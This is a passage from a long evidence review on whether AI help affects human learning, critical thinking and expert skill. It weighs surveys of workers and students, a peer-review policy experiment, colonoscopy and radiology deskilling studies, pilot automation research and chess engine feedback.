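The last row comes from a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it. Students randomly assigned access to AI knew more about the topic than those without it, both immediately and a week later, which is solid evidence that AI can help people learn. The difference between explanation and drafting is weaker evidence, because students who want explanations are probably keener to begin with.

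Even in a randomised trial, researchers control only what the AI offers, and participants decide what to ask it for. In surveys cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, 54% of American science and engineering students used AI to support their own reasoning, and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. An average effect of "having AI" combines both uses, so it could differ between groups of students even if the AI stayed the same.

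This also limits what a better design can achieve. Liu and colleagues expect AI that asks questions to help only slightly, because people will still be tempted to hand over the work. In the Turkish trial, students in the tutoring group couldn't switch to the ordinary version during practice. A student at home who gets tired of hints can open another chatbot, and so can a writer whose AI critic points out flaws but doesn't fix them.

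## What happens to critical thinking in knowledge work?

At work, people mostly decide for themselves when to use AI and how carefully to check it, so researchers have usually studied their critical thinking by asking them about it. The best-known surveys cover all kinds of AI help, of which critique is a small part. People who rely on AI more tend to report thinking less critically, but none of these surveys tested anyone's skill, so they can't show that it has declined. The one large experiment covered here involved reviewers of scientific papers, whose job is criticism.

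### Asking workers about their own thinking

Lee and colleagues recruited 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information and ideas, through an online research platform. Each worker described three real tasks they had done with generative AI. For example, a nurse made a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics, and a trader looked for new strategies. For each task, the workers answered yes or no to whether they had done "any reflective/critical thinking".

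Small checks counted as critical thinking. The researchers introduced the idea with examples such as checking the tone of an AI-written email. One teacher described noticing that an AI picture about hand washing had no soap dispensers and asking for a new one. Even by this standard, workers said they had not thought critically in about two out of five tasks.

Workers rated how much effort six mental activities took with AI compared to without it. For five of them, including recalling facts and putting ideas together, 69% to 79% of ratings were "less" or "much less" effort, and about 5% or fewer were "more". For the sixth, evaluation, 55% of ratings were for less effort and 16% were for more.

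Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find out when people thought critically, allowing each worker a different baseline. The coefficients are changes in the log odds of answering yes, and the last column converts them into multipliers of the odds.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of a yes multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI for this task (per point, 1 to 5) | −0.69 (p < .001) | 0.50 |
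| Confidence in doing the task without AI (per point) | +0.26 (p = .026) | 1.30 |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output (per point) | +0.31 (p = .046) | 1.36 |
| General tendency to reflect on work (per standard deviation) | +0.52 (p < .001) | 1.68 |
| General trust in generative AI (per standard deviation) | −0.01 (p = .967) | 0.99 |

If a worker has a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task, the model's estimate would be 43% with one more point of confidence in the AI and 27% with two more. The links between critical thinking and workers' confidence in themselves are weaker and less certain.

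The kind of task made no clear difference to whether workers reported critical thinking. Of the 936 tasks, 259 involved advice, such as asking the AI to improve a text or check it against a set of rules, which is the closest the survey came to AI critique. Workers were about as likely to report critical thinking on these tasks as on tasks where the AI wrote something for them (coefficient 0.12, p = .83).

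Workers who were more confident in the AI also reported less effort. Each extra point of confidence was associated with a 0.23-point lower effort rating for evaluation, on a scale where one point separates "about the same" from "less effort". The drops for recall, comprehension, analysis and synthesis were between 0.11 and 0.15. Workers who were more confident in their own ability reported slightly more effort on evaluation (0.10) and problem-solving (0.08).

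Trusting an AI may make people stop thinking, and the complacency experiments make that plausible. But easy tasks could produce the same pattern, because people are confident that the AI can do them and there is little to think about. One worker who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said the task was simple, so critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". The statistical model didn't include how difficult each task was or what would happen if it went wrong.

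The workers' reasons for not thinking critically include both complacency and sensible use of time. In 83 of the 319 responses, workers cited trust in the AI or reliance on it, and 55 workers said a task was trivial. Another 44 lacked time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. One marketer left the checking to colleagues whose job it was.

### From doing the work to checking it

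Lee and colleagues also asked workers why activities took more or less effort, and found three shifts in effort. In one, workers spent less effort gathering information and more verifying what the AI had found. A lawyer, for example, could get relevant laws from ChatGPT quickly but then had to check them, because it tended to invent support for whatever he was arguing.

The second shift was from solving a problem to fitting the AI's solution into the rest of the work. One programmer found that altering AI code to match his existing code took more effort than writing new code himself would have. The third was from carrying out a task to "stewardship", the researchers' term for telling the AI what to do, correcting its course and remaining responsible for the result.

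These shifts probably mean that checking makes up a larger share of a smaller total effort, not that workers check more than they used to. Most ratings showed less effort on evaluation with AI than without it, and while 111 workers said the AI made information easier to find, only 56 mentioned extra work verifying it.

Checking an AI's answers is still critical thinking, and a job that is mostly checking could give people plenty of practice. But checking depends on knowledge that people may have gained by doing the work themselves. In the survey, 58 workers reported trouble inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know enough about the subject. Someone who can't read the language of a translation can't do much to evaluate it, even if they want to.

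A few workers described using AI in ways that fit the practice view. One man went through all of ChatGPT's corrections to an important email to improve his style, and said that his later emails needed fewer corrections. Another, who used to ask colleagues to comment on his writing, now asked the AI for alternative versions and worked out what he liked about each. But only 13 of the 319 workers mentioned building their skills as a reason for thinking critically. Others may have learned without intending to, but the survey had no test to detect it.

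### How effort became atrophy

Lee and colleagues measured, at one point in time, how much effort people thought they had made. They didn't test anyone's skill or track whether it changed.

The researchers point out that even the drop in effort has several possible explanations. Workers might have done just as much critical thinking with the AI's support, handed the thinking over to it, or done less. They might also have confused an easier task with easier thinking. The researchers saw signs of this, often among people who were satisfied with the AI's output.

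News reports turned this into a loss of ability. 404 Media's headline was *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”*, and Live Science's was *Using AI reduces your critical thinking skills, Microsoft study warns*. Berger's (2025) Fortune article, *AI might already be warping our brains*, also attributed the words "atrophied and unprepared" to the study.

The words come from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues paraphrase Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people who handle only the exceptions get too little practice to handle them well. They did not find this effect in their own data, which could not have shown it.

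The researchers invited some of this. They write in their introduction that improper use of technologies can damage mental abilities, and in their conclusion they raise the possibility of "diminished skill for independent problem-solving". A blog post from Microsoft Research, where most of them worked, warns of weakening our cognitive "muscles". A more careful article, Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?*, describes the findings as links between confidence and reported thinking, and notes that such surveys can miss a lot.

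### What lies behind a correlation of −0.68

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, reported a correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking among 666 people in the United Kingdom. Gerlich recruited the participants through social media, and nearly half had doctorates.

The questionnaire at the end of the paper shows what the variables were.

| Variable | What people answered questions about |
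|---|---|
| AI use | How often they used AI tools such as virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, and how far they relied on them and trusted them |
| Cognitive offloading | How often they used search engines or a phone to remember things, and how dependent they were on digital devices |
| Critical thinking | How often they evaluated sources and reflected on their own biases, and how confident they were that they could spot fake news |

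People answered all eight critical-thinking questions by rating themselves, and none of the questions required them to find a flaw in an argument. Yet Gerlich writes in the discussion that the scores came from "comprehensive assessments like the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment", which is an actual test with 25 multiple-choice questions and 25 that people answer in their own words.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of evidence about AI's risks, correctly calls the measure a self-assessment scale. Readers of press reports could easily think that people had taken a test. For example, Dolan (2025) wrote in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* that frequent users "demonstrated weaker critical thinking abilities".

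Self-ratings are especially problematic here because good critical thinkers may be more aware of their lapses. Someone who never notices their own biases could sincerely report being very good at spotting fake news. The measures of AI use and critical thinking also overlap, since four of the eight critical-thinking questions were about AI, including one on how often people questioned the motives behind information from AI tools. People who distrust AI will probably use it less and question it more, which could create a negative correlation between AI use and critical-thinking scores even if they think no more critically about anything else.

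The figure of −0.68 is also doubtful, because Gerlich gives the same correlation as −0.49 elsewhere in the paper. The weaker correlation fits the paper's regression better. In that regression, AI use and seven other predictors together explained 24.4% of the variation in critical thinking. AI use alone would explain 24% if the correlation were −0.49, but 46% (0.68 squared) if it were −0.68, and adding predictors can't reduce the share explained.

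Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) didn't address this. It replaced a table that had appeared twice by mistake and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The new table shows how education relates to answers to a single question about how often people do things that require deep concentration, such as reading books or solving puzzles. After rounding, its figures for education match those the original paper gives for critical thinking scores. Two different measures are unlikely to produce the same figures, so at least one set is probably still wrong.

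Gerlich used a mediation analysis to argue that AI use lowers critical thinking by encouraging cognitive offloading. The total association between AI use and critical thinking had a coefficient of −0.42, which shrank to −0.17 when offloading was added to the model. The difference of −0.25, about 60% of the total, is attributed to offloading.

This arithmetic can't show what caused what, because people answered all the questions at once. Offloading in this survey also included habits such as searching Google and setting phone reminders, which many people had long before they used a chatbot. The share depends on which of the paper's correlations are right. By a rough calculation, offloading would account for 57% of the association using the set that includes −0.68, and 38% using the set that includes −0.49.

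The influence could easily run the other way, since people who enjoy working things out may use AI less. One of the older people Gerlich interviewed said they preferred to read several sources and avoided too much AI for fear of losing the ability to analyse. Younger people also used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, and the published regression adjusts for education but not age. Gerlich acknowledges that the study relies on self-reports and calls for experiments and for studies that follow people over several years.

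### Routine use among students

A survey of students comes closer to measuring habits. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) asked 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities how they approached their coursework in general, not just single tasks with AI. The critical thinking questions covered openness to other views and scepticism about claims, while other questions covered reflection and the need to understand why something is true.

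Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely (a standardised coefficient of 0.64). Students whose use was one standard deviation higher rated themselves 0.41 standard deviations lower on critical thinking, 0.66 lower on reflection and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. The pattern was much the same among more advanced students and those with more experience of AI.

Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, and so tended to report lower engagement. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that self-confident workers thought more critically, because they asked workers about confidence in doing the task itself. Someone can be good with computers and still be unable to tell whether a chatbot's account of thermodynamics is right.

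Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may be caught in a "cognitive debt cycle", in which relying on AI weakens their habits of thought and weaker habits make them rely on it more. A single survey can't separate these two effects. Students who never cared much about understanding the material would also hand more of it to AI. The researchers acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, although they refer elsewhere to AI's "persistent effects".

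This survey shares the main weakness of the other two, since it relied on students' own reports that they thought less critically and didn't test whether they did. The analysis also has one or two unexplained errors. For example, the estimated link from trust to reflection through AI use is −0.39, but the published 95% confidence interval, −0.54 to −0.45, doesn't contain that estimate.

Three surveys with similar findings are still some evidence, since the people who say they no longer stop to question things are unlikely to all be mistaken. But the surveys could share a bias, because people have heard that AI makes us lazy and may describe themselves that way. As Lee and colleagues suggest, researchers could avoid some of this bias by setting people tasks or having them think aloud. The randomised tests of students and online volunteers did measure performance, but over short periods and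 mostly on tasks unlike people's jobs.

### An experiment on professional critics

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run during a real round of reviewing at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers read submitted papers, look for weaknesses and recommend whether to accept them. They had good reason to want help because there were more than 24,000 papers to review.

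The conference had two policies. The conservative one banned language models at every stage of reviewing. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to list a paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions to raise, or draft the review. Because even the permissive policy banned AI critique, the experiment mainly tested AI help with reading and writing.

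The researchers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. All had said they would accept either policy, and they reviewed only papers whose authors had allowed AI use. The researchers then found 940 papers with at least one review from each group. Comparing reviews of the same paper prevents a batch of unusually good or bad papers from distorting the result.

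| Reviews of the same paper | Permissive minus conservative | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the paper (1 to 6) | +0.002 | −0.067 to +0.071 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | +0.004 | −0.064 to +0.072 |
| Length in characters | +199 | +44 to +354 |
| Rated quality of the review (−2.5 to +2.5) | −0.007 | −0.112 to +0.097 |

Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% longer, but the groups otherwise hardly differed. The quality ratings came from area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, and were available for 560 of the papers.

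In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues randomised papers instead of reviewers, moving 1,686 papers to the conservative policy and leaving 15,191 under the permissive one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy (by 0.08), but adjusting for review length halved the difference, so they may partly have been rewarding longer reviews.

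Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the small effects harder to interpret. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one banned use. Some reviewers had therefore received AI critique despite the rules. About 15% of reviewers under the permissive policy had asked for a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 41% had used AI to check technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention.

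The policies changed behaviour, but it is uncertain by how much. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported some AI use, 69 percentage points more than under the conservative one. An AI-text detector showed a much smaller gap, classing 48% of sampled reviews from the randomised conservative group as human-written, compared with 35% from the permissive group. The detector can't detect whether reviewers used AI to understand a paper, and reviewers may not admit to breaking a ban, so the true gap could lie between the two.

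This affects how much the near-zero result rules out. By a rough calculation, if the policies changed whether 69% of reviewers used AI, then using it shifted scores by no more than about 0.1 points on average. If the policies changed this for only 13%, the shift could still be half a point.

An average can also hide changes in judgement. If AI help led some reviewers to overlook serious flaws and others to dismiss good papers, the errors could cancel out in the average. The researchers didn't measure how many real flaws each review found, so they can't say whether either group was better at criticism.

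Of the reviewers who used AI, 76% said it had improved their reviews and 57% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations. Yet neither rated quality nor confidence differed between the randomised groups. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey covered people who chose to use AI, and those who benefited most may have been the most likely to answer. The mismatch is still a good reason to be wary when people report that AI has harmed or helped their thinking.

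Kim and colleagues didn't test the same reviewers later without AI. The conservative group shows roughly how people reviewed when AI was banned, which may differ from how they would review without it after months of AI help. Most reviewers had probably used language models in other work, and a single round of reviewing is unlikely to build or destroy a skill that took years to learn.

A follow-up could ban AI for everyone in a later round and plant known flaws in some of the papers. The flaws would have to be easier to find than those in an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted error. If reviewers catch so few flaws to begin with, even a large decline in skill would be almost impossible to detect.

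## Do experts lose skill when software checks their work?

Colonoscopy is better suited than peer review to studying lost skill, because experts do it every day and researchers can count what they find. A doctor guides a camera through a patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

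Detection software analyses the same video and marks anything that looks like a growth. As with an AI critic, an expert does the work, the software points out what they may have missed, and the expert decides whether to believe it. But the software gives no reasons that a doctor could evaluate. Its marks also appear while the doctor is still looking, which makes it more like having a chatbot open while writing an essay than like getting comments on a finished draft.

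### Three months with a polyp detector

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with 648 done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

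The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). This is only slightly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the true number could have fallen or risen by about half.

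### Worse doctors or different patients?

On 1 January 2022, partway through the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 with AI. Doctors may have rushed as a result, though their total workload probably rose by less than this, because the count leaves out the screening examinations they had been doing before. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they rushed.

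The mix of patients changed too. More of them were men in the second period, which should have raised the detection rate, and they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers could adjust for both differences, but not properly for why people had come, because the reason wasn't recorded for 37% of them. If people who can wait for an examination tend to have less to find, clearing a waiting list would lower the detection rate even if the doctors' skill stayed the same.

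This explanation is more plausible because detection was also low when the software was on. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, although Budzyń and colleagues cite pooled trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain why detection was lower than expected both with and without AI.

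Budzyń and colleagues instead think the same figures show that the doctors got worse and the software only partly made up for it. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors working without it had already lost skill by using it at other times. The 25.3% rate is about 3 points from each of the other two, and either gap could be due to chance, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

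The fall was also very uneven. Among the five female doctors, the rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. By a rough calculation, those five doctors account for two-thirds of the total shortfall. There is no obvious reason why software would affect women more. Unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway, which Budzyń and colleagues suggest may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest. Because so much of the fall comes from five people, a confidence interval that treats each examination as independent evidence is probably too narrow.

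Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors hadn't changed for some unrelated reason, because experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time. This is sensible, but it also counts against deskilling, since someone who has done the job for 28 years won't forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Doctors might search less carefully, though, and the researchers' explanation is that relying on AI leaves them less motivated and less focused when it is off. If the effect is real, the doctors probably lost the habit of searching carefully rather than the ability to recognize an adenoma.

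Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the software to spot growths may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. On this view, the shift does harm only when the software is missing or wrong and nobody has kept up the old skill.

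That could be true, but the study has no evidence that doctors got better at other things in exchange. Such an exchange also wouldn't help a patient who comes on a day when the software is off. In their published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials, but they don't discuss the rise in examinations.

### When the software goes away

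A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested what happens after doctors stop using the software altogether. The researchers followed 13 doctors across 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of it. They counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

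| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (still using AI on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using the software as before. The less experienced doctors' overall detection rate stayed somewhat above its original level, mostly because several doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. Once the analysis allowed for this, almost no improvement remained (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

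Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors, unlike the Norwegian ones, were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. The month-long study of news judgements had a similar pattern, with a clear fall just after people used the chatbot and an uncertain one two weeks later.

The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. They also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may have ignored it rather than come to depend on it. The 5 mm threshold leaves out the smallest growths, so a doctor who had stopped looking for those would have scored the same as before.

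The less experienced doctors' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and they might have improved over that period without any software. Because every doctor in the trial used AI, the trial could not show whether they missed out on that improvement.

Another long study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), has the same gap. It tracked a Japanese centre for three years after detection software was installed in half its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with high rates. But the same doctors worked in both kinds of room. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers say this makes it hard to separate the software's direct effects from skills doctors learned by using it.

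In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. They suggest that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's team replies that the cancers averaged 2 cm across, far larger than the subtle growths the software helps with, so the patients in the two kinds of room probably differed. That seems more likely to me than doctors overlooking a 2 cm tumour, but it would mean that matching the patients did not make the two groups fully comparable.

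### Better with the AI, worse when it is wrong

Patients may be no worse off when doctors use AI, even if the doctors lose some skill. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, and the AI group had no more false alarms. This is strong evidence that radiologists perform better with AI. But the trial didn't take the AI away from radiologists who were used to it, so it can't show whether their own skill had changed.

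Budzyń and colleagues' concern about comparison groups could apply here too. If the radiologists reading without AI also used it for other patients, and this had made them less careful, part of the seven-point gap would come from their carelessness rather than from the benefit of AI. There is no evidence that this happened.

Averages like these also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. The AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there on some of the scans.

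| Readers | Called the scan unremarkable without AI | Called it unremarkable after a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Without AI, the three groups read these scans about equally well, but the very experienced readers were much more likely to stick to their reading when the AI disagreed. With only 30 readings in each group, they may have seemed immune to the AI's influence only by chance. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that wrong suggestions also misled very experienced radiologists, though less than beginners.

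AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancer. Like Skitka's students, they had trouble noticing what the aid didn't flag.

Trainees may even reach the right answer and then not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the AI's estimate.

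These experiments measured overreliance on AI while it was present, not loss of skill. They are still relevant to skill loss because experience seems to offer some protection against overreliance, and today's most experienced radiologists gained their experience largely without AI.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automated systems a few at a time. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, about three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a navigation computer.

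Although the pilots were rusty, their manual flying skills had held up well and they rarely made serious errors. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying without both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to move the controls. When the 16 had to fly this way while approaching an unfamiliar airport, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 assignments and from their altitude on 5.

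Keeping track of the flight was harder. Without the navigation computer, seven pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. Nearly all of them remembered how to tune the old equipment and fly to a radio beacon. Their errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

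Casner and colleagues also made some instruments fail and switched off the system that would have announced the failures. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their altitude. Seven pilots said that their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots practise a few familiar failures and that this skill doesn't transfer to others.

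Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure decline directly. Diagnosing a strange fault may be harder than holding a course, and some pilots may never have been good at it. An older study they describe is better evidence of decline. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had retained their control of the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

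Modern pilots still fly, and in principle they could stay sharp by following what the computer does. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots who habitually stop following the automation may lose the skill, or some people may just be worse at concentrating, which would produce the same correlation without any loss of skill. A single test of 16 pilots can't distinguish between these explanations.

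### Losing a skill without noticing

In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) suggest why thinking skills might fade faster than others. Some skills become nearly automatic with enough practice. Others, such as working out what an unexpected reading means, take deliberate effort no matter how much people practise. Research on skill decay finds that people lose these effortful skills faster when they stop practising.

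Macnamara and colleagues infer that AI assistants could damage skills more than an autopilot does, because they take over recognising patterns and weighing possibilities. If so, critical thinking should be especially vulnerable, because finding a hidden assumption in an argument is more like diagnosing a faulty altimeter than holding a steady course. But this is an argument by analogy, and their paper contains no new data. The analogy may also be weak because people practise judging arguments in conversations, meetings and the news, whereas pilots rarely get to practise flying an airliner outside work.

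Their argument about awareness is harder to dismiss. A surgeon who takes a year off knows they may be out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI assistant sees a run of successful operations and has no reason to suspect they couldn't do as well alone, even though they no longer do some of the thinking. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, scores during practice with AI similarly overestimated how well people would do without it.

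Learners have even less to judge themselves by, since they have no earlier performance of their own for comparison. Macnamara and colleagues warn that AI may give them an illusion of understanding, in which they overestimate how much they can explain or assume that the possibilities the AI raised are the only ones. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds the risk of "mis-skilling", in which people learn the AI's mistakes as if they were facts. According to the paper, this can happen at any stage of a career, because even a doctor with decades of experience may be close to a beginner when faced with an unfamiliar condition.

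Learners may benefit instead, though the evidence is limited. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with detection software did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. With only six doctors, the difference may have had nothing to do with the software.

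A future study could fairly easily test whether experts notice a decline in their skill by having doctors estimate their detection rate without AI before showing them the real figure. Budzyń and colleagues worked from existing records, so they couldn't ask the doctors how they thought they were doing. If Macnamara and colleagues are right, the doctors who had lost the most skill would be no more worried than the others.

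## Have years of AI feedback made people better?

Chess and Go tournaments ban computers during play, so their results show how well people play without AI. The records go back decades, and many of the players have trained with computers for years. Professional Go players clearly improved after programs overtook them. The evidence from chess is more mixed, and much depends on how players used the computers' help.

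### What a chess engine shows a player

In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied the free review feature on Lichess, a popular chess website. The feature uses a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and searches for the best move. After a game, players can step through the moves and see how much each one helped or hurt, which move would have been best, and how much better it would have been. Part of a review might look like this, with invented numbers:

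| Move | Chance of winning after the player's move | Chance after the best move | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 54% | 55% | 1 point |
| 22 | 53% | 54% | 1 point |
| 23 | 26% | 53% | 27 points |

The player can see that move 23 lost the game, but the engine gives no verbal explanation. To find the reason, the player has to work through the moves that would have followed.

The engine's verdicts are extremely reliable. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict a player's average score per game (1 for a win, half for a draw):

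*expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).*

Stockfish 16, the engine in the study, is rated 3,641. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player ever, peaked at 2,882, so he would score about 12 points in 1,000 games against it.

### Computers as sparring partners

Early chess computers mainly served as opponents. They went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but hardly reached Soviet players until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this delay as a natural experiment, with records of about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Western players' ratings rose relative to Soviet players' while only the West had the computers, and the two groups converged again after 1989.

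The average gain was about 11 Elo points, which by the formula above would raise a player's expected score against former equals from 50% to 51.6%. That is small, but the researchers knew only which region players lived in, not whether they used a computer. If a third of Western players trained with one and the rest gained nothing, that third would have gained about 33 points on average.

Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for more specific signs that the computers were responsible. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time benefited, and they benefited more where there were fewer chess events to practise at. Early computers also varied their play too little to be good opponents when they had the white pieces, which move first, so people usually trained with white themselves. Their play improved more with white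 than with black, although that difference could be due to chance.

Players with access to computers were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers don't make the careless mistakes that tired people do, so players who trained with them got less practice at exploiting such mistakes.

### Who asks for a review, and after which games

A Lichess review is much closer to AI critique, because it comments on finished work. Riedl and Bogert analysed 403,010 games that about 52,000 people played against bots. They chose these games because Lichess shows that somebody requested a review but not who, and when the opponent is a bot, the request almost certainly came from the human player.

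People had an 11% chance of asking for a review after a loss and a 21% chance after a win. Reviewing wins more often than losses is a poor way to find mistakes. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to review their losses.

On a scale from 0 to 100, players' accuracy in later games was 0.05 points higher for each loss they had reviewed and 0.05 points lower for each win they had reviewed. Even if the reviews caused these differences, a player would have to review 20 losses to gain one point, and average accuracy was already 88.

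Players who review their losses are probably more eager to improve in other ways too. When Riedl and Bogert tried to correct for this, they estimated that neither reviewing wins nor reviewing losses affected learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, had concluded in its abstract that feedback on failures improved later performance.

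The correction is open to doubt. It relies partly on when players first used the review feature and treats that timing as unrelated to motivation, but keen players probably try it sooner. The corrected model also seems to adjust for whether the player lost the same game in which it measures accuracy. Accurate play helps prevent losses, so this adjustment could hide some real improvement. The study is a good reason to doubt that reviews do much for the average casual player, but it doesn't show that they are useless to someone who studies them. It also covered only each player's first 50 games against bots, which took an average of 53 days.

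Riedl and Bogert found that the gap between strong and weak players widened with reviews. Accuracy rose by 0.037 points per review among the stronger half and by 0.021 among the weaker half. These figures don't correct for motivation, so they don't show that the reviews caused the improvement. But in Gaessler and Piezunka's study, where players trained against computers, weaker players gained most. This might be because training against a computer requires a player to play, whereas a player can easily open a review of a win and learn nothing from it.

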